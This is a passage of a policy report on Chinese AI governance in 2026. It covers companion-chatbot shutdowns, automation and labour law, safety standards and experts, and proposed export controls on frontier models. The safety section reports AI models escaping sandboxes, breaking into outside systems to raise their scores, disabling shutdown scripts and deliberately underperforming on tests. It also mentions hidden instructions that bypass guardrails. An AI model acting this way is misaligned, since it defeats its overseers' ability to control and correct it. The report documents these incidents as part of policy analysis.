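ByteDance's Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, told users on 3 July that its custom characters would go offline on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that the notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason and warned that users could not recover their data in the app after 15 October. On the morning of 4 July, Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would switch off its humanlike characters on 10 July, five days before the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao sent a similar alert, according to local media reports cited in The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

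The rules did not ban companions for adults, and they encourage some uses, such as company for older people. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reports that the companies blamed uncertainty, because regulators had not yet published specific compliance standards. TC260 had invited submissions for such a standard months earlier. ByteDance pointed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and analysts told Lv that other companies might also move risky features out of their main products. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard similar worries from many technology companies when she visited that summer. She writes in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* that some removed their AI agents from app stores.

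Many adult users were angry. Some argued that if regulators wanted to protect children, companies could check users' identities or charge for access instead. Others were grieving. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, citing Bloomberg, quoted posts from people who had lost a relationship of several years overnight and cried every day. The OECD's database of AI incidents records the shutdowns in *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress* (2026). Article 20 required only advance notice, and Doubao gave twelve days. None of the reports mentions an official reply to these users.

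Some specialised apps did roughly what the users had suggested. EVE and MoMood now require adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number, according to the overseas edition of People's Daily. Some platforms also lock minors out from 10 pm to 6 am.

These checks have not worked very well. A month after the rules took effect, Beijing News's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) described a girl in her last year of junior secondary school who had four accounts on one companion app. Three were adult accounts with no time limit and mostly romantic storylines, and the ban on virtual partners had made no difference to her. Minors also have a reason to avoid the protected mode. A Beijing pupil told People's Daily that it only let her ask about homework.

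Enforcement against individual apps also looks patchy. In May 2026, OECD's *AI Virtual Companion Apps Expose Minors to Sexual and Violent Content* (2026) listed 筑梦岛, apparently the same Dreamland app that Shanghai had ordered to clean up eleven months earlier. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Providers must set a deadline for answering users' complaints and report the outcome. Users can also challenge an app that wrongly treats them as minors. As with the 2023 rules, neither process lets users seek changes to the rules themselves.

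### Robotaxis, dismissals and the courts

The evidence on jobs is much thinner. Sacks writes that Wuhan's taxi drivers protested after Baidu introduced a fleet of driverless taxis, which they saw as a threat to their livelihoods, and that the protests caught the attention of China's leaders. She does not claim that the protests changed robotaxi policy. She also writes that courts around the country have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI, but she gives no dates, courts or case names.

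Chinese labour law helps explain how a dismissed worker can win. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer can end a contract if "objective circumstances" have changed so much that nobody can perform it and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. A company that replaces a translator with software may say that AI is such a change. The translator can answer that the company chose to buy the software, so nothing outside its control made the contract impossible to perform. If a court accepts this, the dismissal is unlawful, and the translator can ask for the job back or for twice the normal severance pay. It is unclear which of these arguments persuaded the judges in Sacks's cases.

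Such a ruling makes it more expensive to replace workers but doesn't stop a company from doing it. It also does little for taxi drivers. A driver who rents a cab and loses half his passengers to robotaxis still has his contract, and nobody has dismissed him. He has no obvious employer to sue, which may be one reason drivers protested.

Courts are also becoming more open to claims from people harmed by AI. Sacks reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, in matters ranging from self-driving cars to price discrimination. Academics with government ties have proposed going further by requiring providers to prove they were not responsible. That would matter to a parent who suspects that a chatbot harmed a child but cannot see how the system works. The September ruling slightly narrows the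 contrast Singer and Sheehan had drawn between China's reliance on the CAC and California's companion law, which lets users sue for damages.

The closest China has come to a national response on job losses was a promise in November 2026 from the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency. At a briefing mainly about planned AI legislation, an official said the government would monitor AI's effect on employment and offer affected workers a safety net. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, interpreted this partly as a sign that Beijing fears large-scale social disruption. In SBS's account, the official gave no benefits, start date or eligibility rules, and did not mention the Wuhan drivers or any court case. Protests and lawsuits may have pushed the agency towards this promise, but nobody has documented a connection. The agency also plans China's industrial growth, so it will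 be monitoring the effects on employment of a technology it is trying to spread.

### Responding to anger and giving people a say

Sacks argues that Chinese rules often follow incidents because the party has to show some responsiveness to society to keep power. This constrains the government, and people who complain sometimes benefit. But people have a say only if they can raise a matter themselves, see the options before officials choose, and try again with allies if they lose. Although Wuhan's drivers could show their anger, they could not vote on how many robotaxis the city should allow or support a party that promised fewer.

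Drivers also cannot easily organise, because the only legal trade unions in China belong to a federation that the party controls. They cannot form an independent union to bargain over automation. Similarly, Article 5 of the companion chatbot rules has industry associations write standards and guide companies, but no article gives parents' or users' groups a comparable role. Members of the public can submit individual complaints and reports.

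The state decides which complaints to act on. Parents and adult users both had strong feelings about companion chatbots in 2026. The parents' fears fitted the government's long-running campaign against youth addiction, and the party's newspaper printed them at length. Adult users wanted the government to leave their companions alone, or at least to make the rules clear enough for companies to keep the chatbots running. They made a workable proposal for identity checks, but still lost the characters they had created on the biggest apps.

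Censorship makes it hard to know how many other complaints had no effect. Sacks reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to invent political rumours and stir up "feelings of confrontation". After such a warning, a driver who calls on others to stop work or a writer who blames the party's AI policy for lost jobs has more reason to be careful than a mother worried about her son's bedtime. None of these accounts documents a criticism of AI that censors removed, but newspapers seldom learn of posts that were deleted or that people were too afraid to write. The complaints that outsiders can trace are therefore mostly ones that the authorities were willing to hear, and they probably make the government look more responsive than it is.

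## Party leaders, ministries and experts in China's AI safety policy

Taxi drivers and parents in China can point to harm from AI, but there is no comparable group of victims for loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Chinese officials have written about this danger since at least 2024, and they seem to have learned of it mostly from scientists and from incidents abroad.

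### From the party leadership to the companies

Decisions on severe AI risks pass through roughly four levels. The party leadership and the State Council set priorities in speeches and joint guidelines. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the ministries for planning, industry and science turn these into regulations and policies. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical requirements, and state-backed institutes test models. Companies form the lowest level, although some help write the standards.

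TC260 is influential because of how Chinese standards work. Mandatory standards bind companies much as regulations do, and regulators can make recommended standards, which are otherwise voluntary, a condition of approval. The Geopolitechs commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC was using TC260 to stay influential without rushing out new binding rules. The CAC still issues binding rules, such as the 2026 rules on companion chatbots.

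On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up a working group solely for AI safety. Previously, a group that also covered quantum computing did most of this work. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China lists his four deputies, who come from the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre for evaluating the security of information technology, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. No consumer group, trade union or independent charity holds a leadership post.

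At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's six priorities for 2026 were more immediate, including companion chatbots, personal data, and the safety of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Loss of control is not listed by name, though the work on agents probably covers part of it.

The testing is also less complete than the plans for it. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness, and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas. CAICT has also published its results without naming the systems tested, so readers could learn that many AI agents on phones and other devices struggled to refuse malicious tasks, but not which ones.

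### How loss of control entered official documents

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, presenting it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had launched the year before. The framework, reproduced in English in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), already covered loss of human control, alongside more familiar problems such as bias, false information and weapons.

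TC260 published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, adding five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed that this version was not binding, but thought it might preview future standards and possibly regulations.

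Not every state expert considered loss of control urgent. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but rated the risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

The risk looked less remote after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, told a press conference that some frontier models had escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test them, and entered real systems. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists this among five security challenges that Wang described.

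Thirteen days later, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke into outside systems to raise their scores. It also says that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction will exceed human control. One of the framework's five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times. But it also calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority", and nothing in these passages suggests that TC260 wants developers to slow down.

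Chinese models have shown similar problems. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around a sandbox during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Concordia AI, a private research group based in Beijing and Singapore, had reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it wrote that its risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both findings appear in the archive of its *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI can warn officials but cannot order a company to fix anything.

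On 9 October, the party leadership and the cabinet issued guidelines calling for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Most of the text, as Reuters summarised it, concerns growth through advanced technology, such as humanoid robots and drones, and the danger of investment bubbles. The guidelines hold officials accountable for major losses caused by blind investment, but Reuters mentions no similar provision for officials who neglect AI safety.

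On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said the agency would speed up comprehensive AI legislation. In the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's wording, the planned safety standards and ethical norms will cover the whole life cycle of a model, and the legislation is a separate item. Some news reports instead took the statement to mean a law covering the whole life cycle, from development to use. The difference matters because a standard may be voluntary. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* adds that companies will get transition periods and detailed guidance.

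The table shows how much of this binds anyone.

| Document | Issuer | What it contains on loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | CAC and six other agencies | Nothing specific | Binding on services to the public |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | National legislature | General support for risk monitoring and AI safety | Binding law, but no new duties for AI developers |
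| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | CAC, planning agency and industry ministry | Developers should detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Government policy, with no reported penalty |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260, under CAC guidance | A principle of human control, and examples of models evading it | Guidance |
| Party and cabinet guidelines, October 2026 | Party leadership and State Council | Monitoring, warning and emergency response | Instructions to officials |
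| Statement of 3 November 2026 | Planning agency | Plans for legislation and standards, and a call to disclose incidents | None by itself |

The May policy is the hardest to classify. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes its provisions as requirements for developers. It says that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does, and uses the term "operational loss of control". However, a policy document normally leaves penalties to other laws. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, believes would be the first of its kind in the world. Once in force, the standard will give companies firmer duties than any of the three frameworks does.

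### How experts gain influence

The best-known expert body is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading institutions launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. A few Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Their concerns gained standing in 2023, when prominent Chinese experts took part in Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes, these experts built a Chinese counterpart.

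Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan already had access to officials. Fu is a former deputy foreign minister, Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue advises the State Council. The association is a network of existing institutions and uses an address and phone number at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industry among people worried about safety. The association's name may reflect the same balance between safety and industry, since "safety" comes first in English and "development" comes first in Chinese.

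The association's leaders claim to have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, though they could not establish the exact relationship. The association mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. As of mid-2025 it did not test models itself, unlike the British and American institutes, and it had no power to impose safety requirements on developers. Singer and colleagues expected its members to gain influence mainly through their own institutions. The chair and one deputy of TC260's working group come from member institutions, which fits that forecast. A seat in the working group probably gives an expert more influence over Chinese companies than membership in the association does.

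Legal scholars take a different route by drafting AI laws before the government does. One group, based around the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, has repeatedly updated a "Model Law" on AI. Another, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft in 2024. Neither draft has official status. In spring 2026 both groups published articles that gave more attention to extreme risks. The academy's scholars wanted developers to monitor, assess and prevent disasters that could result from a technical loss of control, and would extend these duties to agents. The university's scholars called for emergency procedures and a way to hold people accountable. The two groups increasingly share authors, which may make it easier for officials to borrow from their work.

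Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University in Shanghai, proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-weight and other open-source models. They argued that such models did not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in ability could change this quickly. The centre would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, but the newsletter's summary of the plan mentions no role for the public.

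It is hard to measure how much any of this has changed policy. The academy's scholars wrote of "monitoring, early warning, and emergency response" in the spring, and very similar wording appeared in documents from the planning agency in July, TC260 in September and the party leadership in October. But Xi had already used the same formula at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, so the scholars may have been repeating him. Experts may also have influenced Xi's speech, as Singer and colleagues suggest. The later documents cannot settle the question, because each level of the Chinese state is expected to echo the one above it.

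### Why China still has no comprehensive AI law

As of 4 November 2026, China had no national law devoted to AI, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan.

Official statements became more supportive of AI legislation during 2026, but no draft appeared. In March, the news service etnet reported that the standing committee of the National People's Congress, which handles most national legislation, had promised only to step up research on AI legislation. The State Council's plan of 11 May promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. Yet National Law Review's translation, *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), shows that none of the 14 draft laws the State Council planned to submit to the legislature concerns AI. The legislature's own plan for the year had 15 bills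 carried over and 19 new ones, and etnet's summary of it highlights finance and mentions no AI law. In July the planning agency spoke of speeding up an "AI Law" by name, and in November it returned to the broader phrase about comprehensive legislation, but it gave no date for a first reading either time.

One reason for the delay is that the government has had other ways to act. AI Safety in China interprets the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law as part of a strategy to add AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. Cities and provinces are also writing their own AI laws. In October, the state magazine Outlook described these local laws as exploratory steps toward national safety rules, a role similar to that of the CAC's "interim" rules.

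Another reason is doubt about fixing rules early. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, argues in the People's Daily article *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that trying to write perfect rules early is unrealistic and could stifle the technology. The leadership's wish for growth is also a reason to wait. A comprehensive law would also force the CAC and the planning, industry and science ministries to settle who controls what. They can postpone that as long as each issues its own documents.

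The delay also affects the public, because the legislature normally publishes a bill for comment after its first reading, while party guidelines have no such stage. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that research institutes, specialist bodies and companies worked on version 3.0, and mentions no public consultation. TC260 does circulate some drafts, including a guide to using AI agents safely, but only people with technical knowledge are likely to have much to say about them. Someone who objects to the final framework can write an article or approach an official, but has little to challenge in court because the framework imposes no duties.

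### What reliance on experts gains and loses

The strongest argument for this system is that it can add a new risk to official policy within weeks. About two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, TC260 had published a framework that described models attacking real systems during tests. Its drafters did not need to win a legislative majority or wait for the public to understand the problem. Few people in any country can follow a technical report on deceptive models, and China has put some of them in positions where they can write standards.

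The response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers, was similarly fast. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February 2026. The national emergency centre followed in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about a week later. The manual's title alone drew over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. The agencies were informing the public, which is the first step on IAP2's scale. Ordinary users had still affected policy without being consulted, because OpenClaw's rapid spread had alarmed officials.

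Quick changes to written policy do not guarantee action, however. CAICT could add loss of control to its benchmark in February and still leave parts of that benchmark out of its next round of tests. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that the experts' international work had not yet led to rigorous domestic testing of Chinese frontier models. The planned mandatory standard may partly address this criticism, depending on what it requires and who checks compliance.

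The experts also depend on the people they advise. Officials decide who sits on a working group, and an adviser who loses an argument there cannot go to an opposition legislator or campaign for a different government, as a scientist in a democracy could. Chinese scientists can publish, but according to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Advisers therefore have a reason to present safety as helping development and to leave out proposals that officials would dislike.

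A pause in development would probably be one of these. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported the government's position in September, after American AI executives called for a slower pace. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. If he is right, the leadership's priorities limit Chinese policy more than any lack of technical understanding does.

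Experts seem to have real influence over which risks appear in official documents, but much less over how far the state will restrict companies to address those risks.

### Censorship and technical safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for political threats as well as technical failures. In a September 2026 essay, state security minister Chen Yixin named six main risks from AI, including danger to the political regime. He also warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

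Engineers also use much the same methods to address the two concerns: they filter the training data, train the model to refuse, and then try to trick it. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that attackers could use hidden instructions to bypass a model's guardrails and make it produce "illegal information", which in China can mean a recipe for a weapon or a call to end one-party rule. Some of the association's member institutes test for both kinds of output, including answers that harm China's national image and advice on making dangerous chemicals.

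The November draft on AI data rules would likewise require companies to prevent output that endangers national security, violates privacy or copyright, or goes against "mainstream values". All of these appear in one list in etnet's account. A People's Daily article on the legal tools for AI mixes the subjects in the same way, and includes the case of a man in Jiangsu whom police detained for using AI to spread a false story that two officials had been punished.

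This overlap could help technical safety. The CAC could demand evidence that a model will shut down on command, using its existing security assessments and its power to suspend a service. A government without a censorship system would have to create such assessments and powers from scratch, and companies could resist them more easily.

A model can refuse every banned political question and still disable its shutdown script, so passing one kind of test is weak evidence that it would pass the other. Brussee's finding that the CAC holds its firmest views on censorship suggests that the agency would put censorship tests first if staff or time ran short. Outsiders would also struggle to correct a bad choice. An engineer who believed that the CAC had approved a dangerous model could complain to the agency, but if the complaint had no effect and the engineer posted it online, the CAC would have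 the power to remove the post.

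## China's 2026 export controls on frontier models

Announcement 48, which the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026, has more force than most of China's documents on severe AI risks. The ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending China's most advanced AI technology abroad. They also required companies to register such exports from that day, before anyone had commented on the proposal.

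The proposal would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the commerce ministry has revised several times since 2001. Twenty-three are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries want to ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Among the AI technologies, they would ban exports of six and require licences for 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

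### The Manus sale

The government had already shown that it could block a foreign takeover of an AI company without such a rule. Manus, a Chinese start-up, attracted wide attention in spring 2025 with an AI agent. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Less than two weeks later, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation, according to the magazine Nanfengchuang. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, part of the National Development and Reform Commission, banned the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that the deal was over and that it was independent again.

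Chinese officials stopped Manus's sale to Meta using their power to review foreign investment. The reviews cover broad fields such as "key technologies" and do not specify how capable an AI agent must be before its sale needs approval, so Manus's founders and Meta had no threshold to check in advance. They also could not challenge the decision in court, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final.

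The draft catalogue would give companies like Manus more warning, because founders could check its thresholds before talking to a buyer. An agent's technology would need a licence if it met any one of several tests, such as breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 cooperating agents at once, or choosing among at least 200 outside tools. Each test also sets minimum rates of accuracy, success or agreement. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, adds that moving the company's legal home abroad would not take a deal out of China's reach. Officials could still use the investment review to block a sale even if the technology met none of these tests.

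### Three tests for a covered model

The main entry on large models covers their "core technology". This includes the weights (the trained parameters), key checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. It applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
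- it is at a "global leading" level, meaning that it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Press accounts differ on how these tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes controls on models that were trained on "important data" and also have at least 2 trillion parameters, but the ministries' annex lists these as two separate entries. Important data is a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on such data and offered as a service would need a licence whatever its size, unless anyone can lawfully obtain the data. A model would also be exempt if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it meets further safeguards.

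Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model can qualify for one of these exceptions and still meet one of the three tests. For example, a 3-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on public web pages would need a licence under the annex but not under the newspaper's version. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, fall under an outright ban.

The table applies the tests to four Chinese models, using figures from Nanfengchuang. None of them is thought to reach the compute line.

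| Model | Parameters | Does it meet a test? | Treatment of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Over 2 trillion | Yes, on parameters | Exempt, because they are already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Yes, on parameters | The open version is exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Yes, on parameters | Licence needed, because the model is closed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes, if officials accept that it ranks in the top ten | Exempt, because they are already public |

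As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The ministries probably borrowed the number, since the same figure appears in a 2023 American executive order and in California's law on frontier AI.

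Many Chinese developers use a sparse design called mixture of experts, which can let a model pass the parameter test while falling far short on compute. The model is divided into many specialised parts, and each token, or fragment of text, passes through only a few of them. The usual estimate of training compute, six times parameters times tokens, then counts only the parameters in use. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B suggests that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, such a model would need 10²⁶ / (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰), or about 175 trillion, training tokens. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need about 7 trillion.

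Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, which gives them a strong reason to choose sparse designs, so a compute threshold alone would miss their best models. The parameter test covers those models, but ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid it by building a model with slightly under 2 trillion parameters. Companies may not want to stay below that limit for long. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

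The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. The annex refers to evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms but names none, and the ranking can be for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. Models often rank differently on these measures. A small, cheap model could therefore be covered because millions of people use it. And if two competitors drop out of a ranking, a company whose model was twelfth when negotiations began might need a licence by the time it delivers.

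### Publishing weights and selling access

A company can still earn money abroad without a licence from a model that meets a test. The commerce ministry says the need for a licence depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In its answers to reporters, which IT之家 reprinted, the ministry sorted the common ways of doing business abroad roughly as follows.

| What the company does with a covered model | Proposed treatment |
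|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or other devices | No licence |
| Relies on weights or papers already published | No licence |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | Ordinary licence |

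According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the controls would not cover open-weight models that have already been released, and future releases could receive an automatic licence. The ministry says that exports with such a licence could basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. If so, the policy would do little to slow open releases.

Even with automatic licences, a developer that now decides alone when to put a model online would have to tell the government first. Officials could also later make approval less automatic without changing the three tests. The full conditions for these licences are not yet public. They apply only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish a model that fell under one of the bans. ChinaTalk saw an incentive for companies to rush out large models before the rule is final, while publication still puts them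 outside the controls.

Companies that publish their model weights often keep their training code and data preparation methods private, and exporting these would still require a licence. A foreign laboratory could download and modify Kimi K3, but could not buy Moonshot's unpublished training methods without Chinese approval.

The proposal worried some foreign users of Chinese models. Shivam (2026) wrote in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek and Qwen could face uncertainty about future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use. The exemption for published technology should protect models these businesses have already downloaded, so companies planning to build products on future models have more reason to worry.

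### Registration first, comments second

The public could comment by email, fax or letter from 16 October to 15 November, which is close to the usual period for Chinese regulations. People could comment on the choice of technologies, the thresholds, the controls and the exemptions. But registration was compulsory from the first day and remains so until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also applies to exports already under way. For example, a start-up halfway through licensing its agent to a Malaysian customer had to register the deal while the ministries were still taking comments on whether to list such agents.

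Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let it come under a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the required information, including the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Registration is not a licence, and companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and thinks officials want data on exports before they settle the licensing rules. The ministry similarly said it wanted to understand demand and prevent risks.

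The ministry told reporters that, before publishing the draft, it had organised assessments by research institutes and industry bodies and listened fully to the views of major companies. It described the public comment period as a way of hearing opinions "on a wider scale". A legal guide published by Mondaq cites July 2026 reports that regulators were discussing tiered export controls on frontier models with leading AI companies. These companies may have influenced the thresholds, which everyone else could only respond to once the draft was published.

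It is hard to tell what companies and investors did during that month. Lawyers advised clients to review unfinished contracts, shared research projects and transfers within a corporate group. Reports from the period mention no cancelled investment, published company submission or formal protest by a foreign government, but companies and governments often make such objections in private. The Chinese and American governments were making progress in talks on AI safety when the draft appeared, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

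No final catalogue appears to have followed by late November. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register are both unsettled.

The previous major revision of the catalogue suggests that comments could influence the current one, though the process may be slow. On 30 December 2022, the commerce ministry proposed deleting 32 entries and adding seven, with comments due by 28 January 2023. The final version came almost 11 months after that deadline and added only four entries. Lawyers at Han Kun found that the ministries had considered industry's views and narrowed or clarified some proposed entries on advanced technologies. If the current revision takes as long, companies will be registering exports until about October 2027.

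### Who grants a licence, and whether a company can sue

According to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020), a company exporting restricted technology must get a letter of intent from the authorities before it negotiates and a final permit before it transfers anything. Rules that the two ministries issued in 2009 give these decisions to provincial commerce departments, which consult provincial science departments. It is unclear whether the central government would leave decisions about a frontier model to local officials, especially after its own agencies stepped in to stop the Manus sale.

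CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of the July 2025 catalogue that the document does not describe how officials review an application. The 2023 catalogue allows bans on very broad grounds, including protecting national security, the public interest and public morality. The Foreign Trade Law also lets the commerce ministry, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban or restrict a technology outside the catalogue, so the ministry could stop a company whose model met none of the three tests.

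On paper, China's regulations on technology imports and exports let a company that is refused a licence sue or ask for administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews the decision. Manus and Meta had less recourse. But the company could lose the right to sue if officials decided that its model was a dual-use technology, with both military and civilian uses. Such technologies come under the separate Export Control Law, which allows only reconsideration and makes the result final.

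Even a company that gets to court would probably have to persuade judges that officials were wrong about national security, in a system where courts answer to the party. There seems to be no well-known case of a company overturning a refusal this way. An AI company also depends on the government for other approvals, including permission to offer its chatbot in China, so it may prefer to negotiate.

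### Security and bargaining power

The ministry's main stated reason is security. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could use some of the listed technologies, such as AI that writes and disguises harmful code, to attack critical information infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. Xinhua says the aim is to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, an idea that also recurs in China's AI safety framework. The spokesperson called the revision routine, said it followed international practice, and denied it was aimed at any country.

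Some observers did not see the draft as routine. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that China was targeting industries where it has a growing lead, and signalling that calmer relations with the West would not keep it from acting. ChinaTalk says the catalogue has recently served as a collection of technologies that other countries depend on and that China can withhold. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw the draft as a response to Western countries' demands for sovereignty over key technologies. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, described it as retaliation for American limits on chip exports.

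Supporters of the policy have made a similar argument about bargaining power. A commentary on the Hong Kong site HK01 praised the draft for protecting the country's "core assets" and giving China something to bargain with. It argued that the United States controls equipment at the start of the supply chain, and China can now control applications and advanced manufacturing.

The list supports both explanations. The bans on malicious code and on models trained with core data fit the security argument well. Licences for designing memory chips, or for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster, look more like protection of commercial secrets.

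The rules for large models are the hardest to explain as protection against misuse. A criminal who wants a powerful model without safeguards would do best with published weights, which anyone can copy and alter. Yet publishing weights would get an automatic licence, while selling the same weights privately to one identified customer could require a full review. This makes more sense if the government mainly worries about losing ownership of the technology and the advantage that comes with it. Open models, by contrast, win Chinese companies users and influence abroad, and officials may think the models are not yet dangerous enough to justify giving up those benefits.

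The draft also fits an earlier pattern of changing the catalogue during a dispute. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the list. The state news agency then quoted a trade expert who advised ByteDance to consider halting its negotiations. Whatever the officials' motives, the change gave them a say in a sale already under way. The United States has also intervened suddenly. In June 2026 its Commerce Department asked the American company Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction.

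## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

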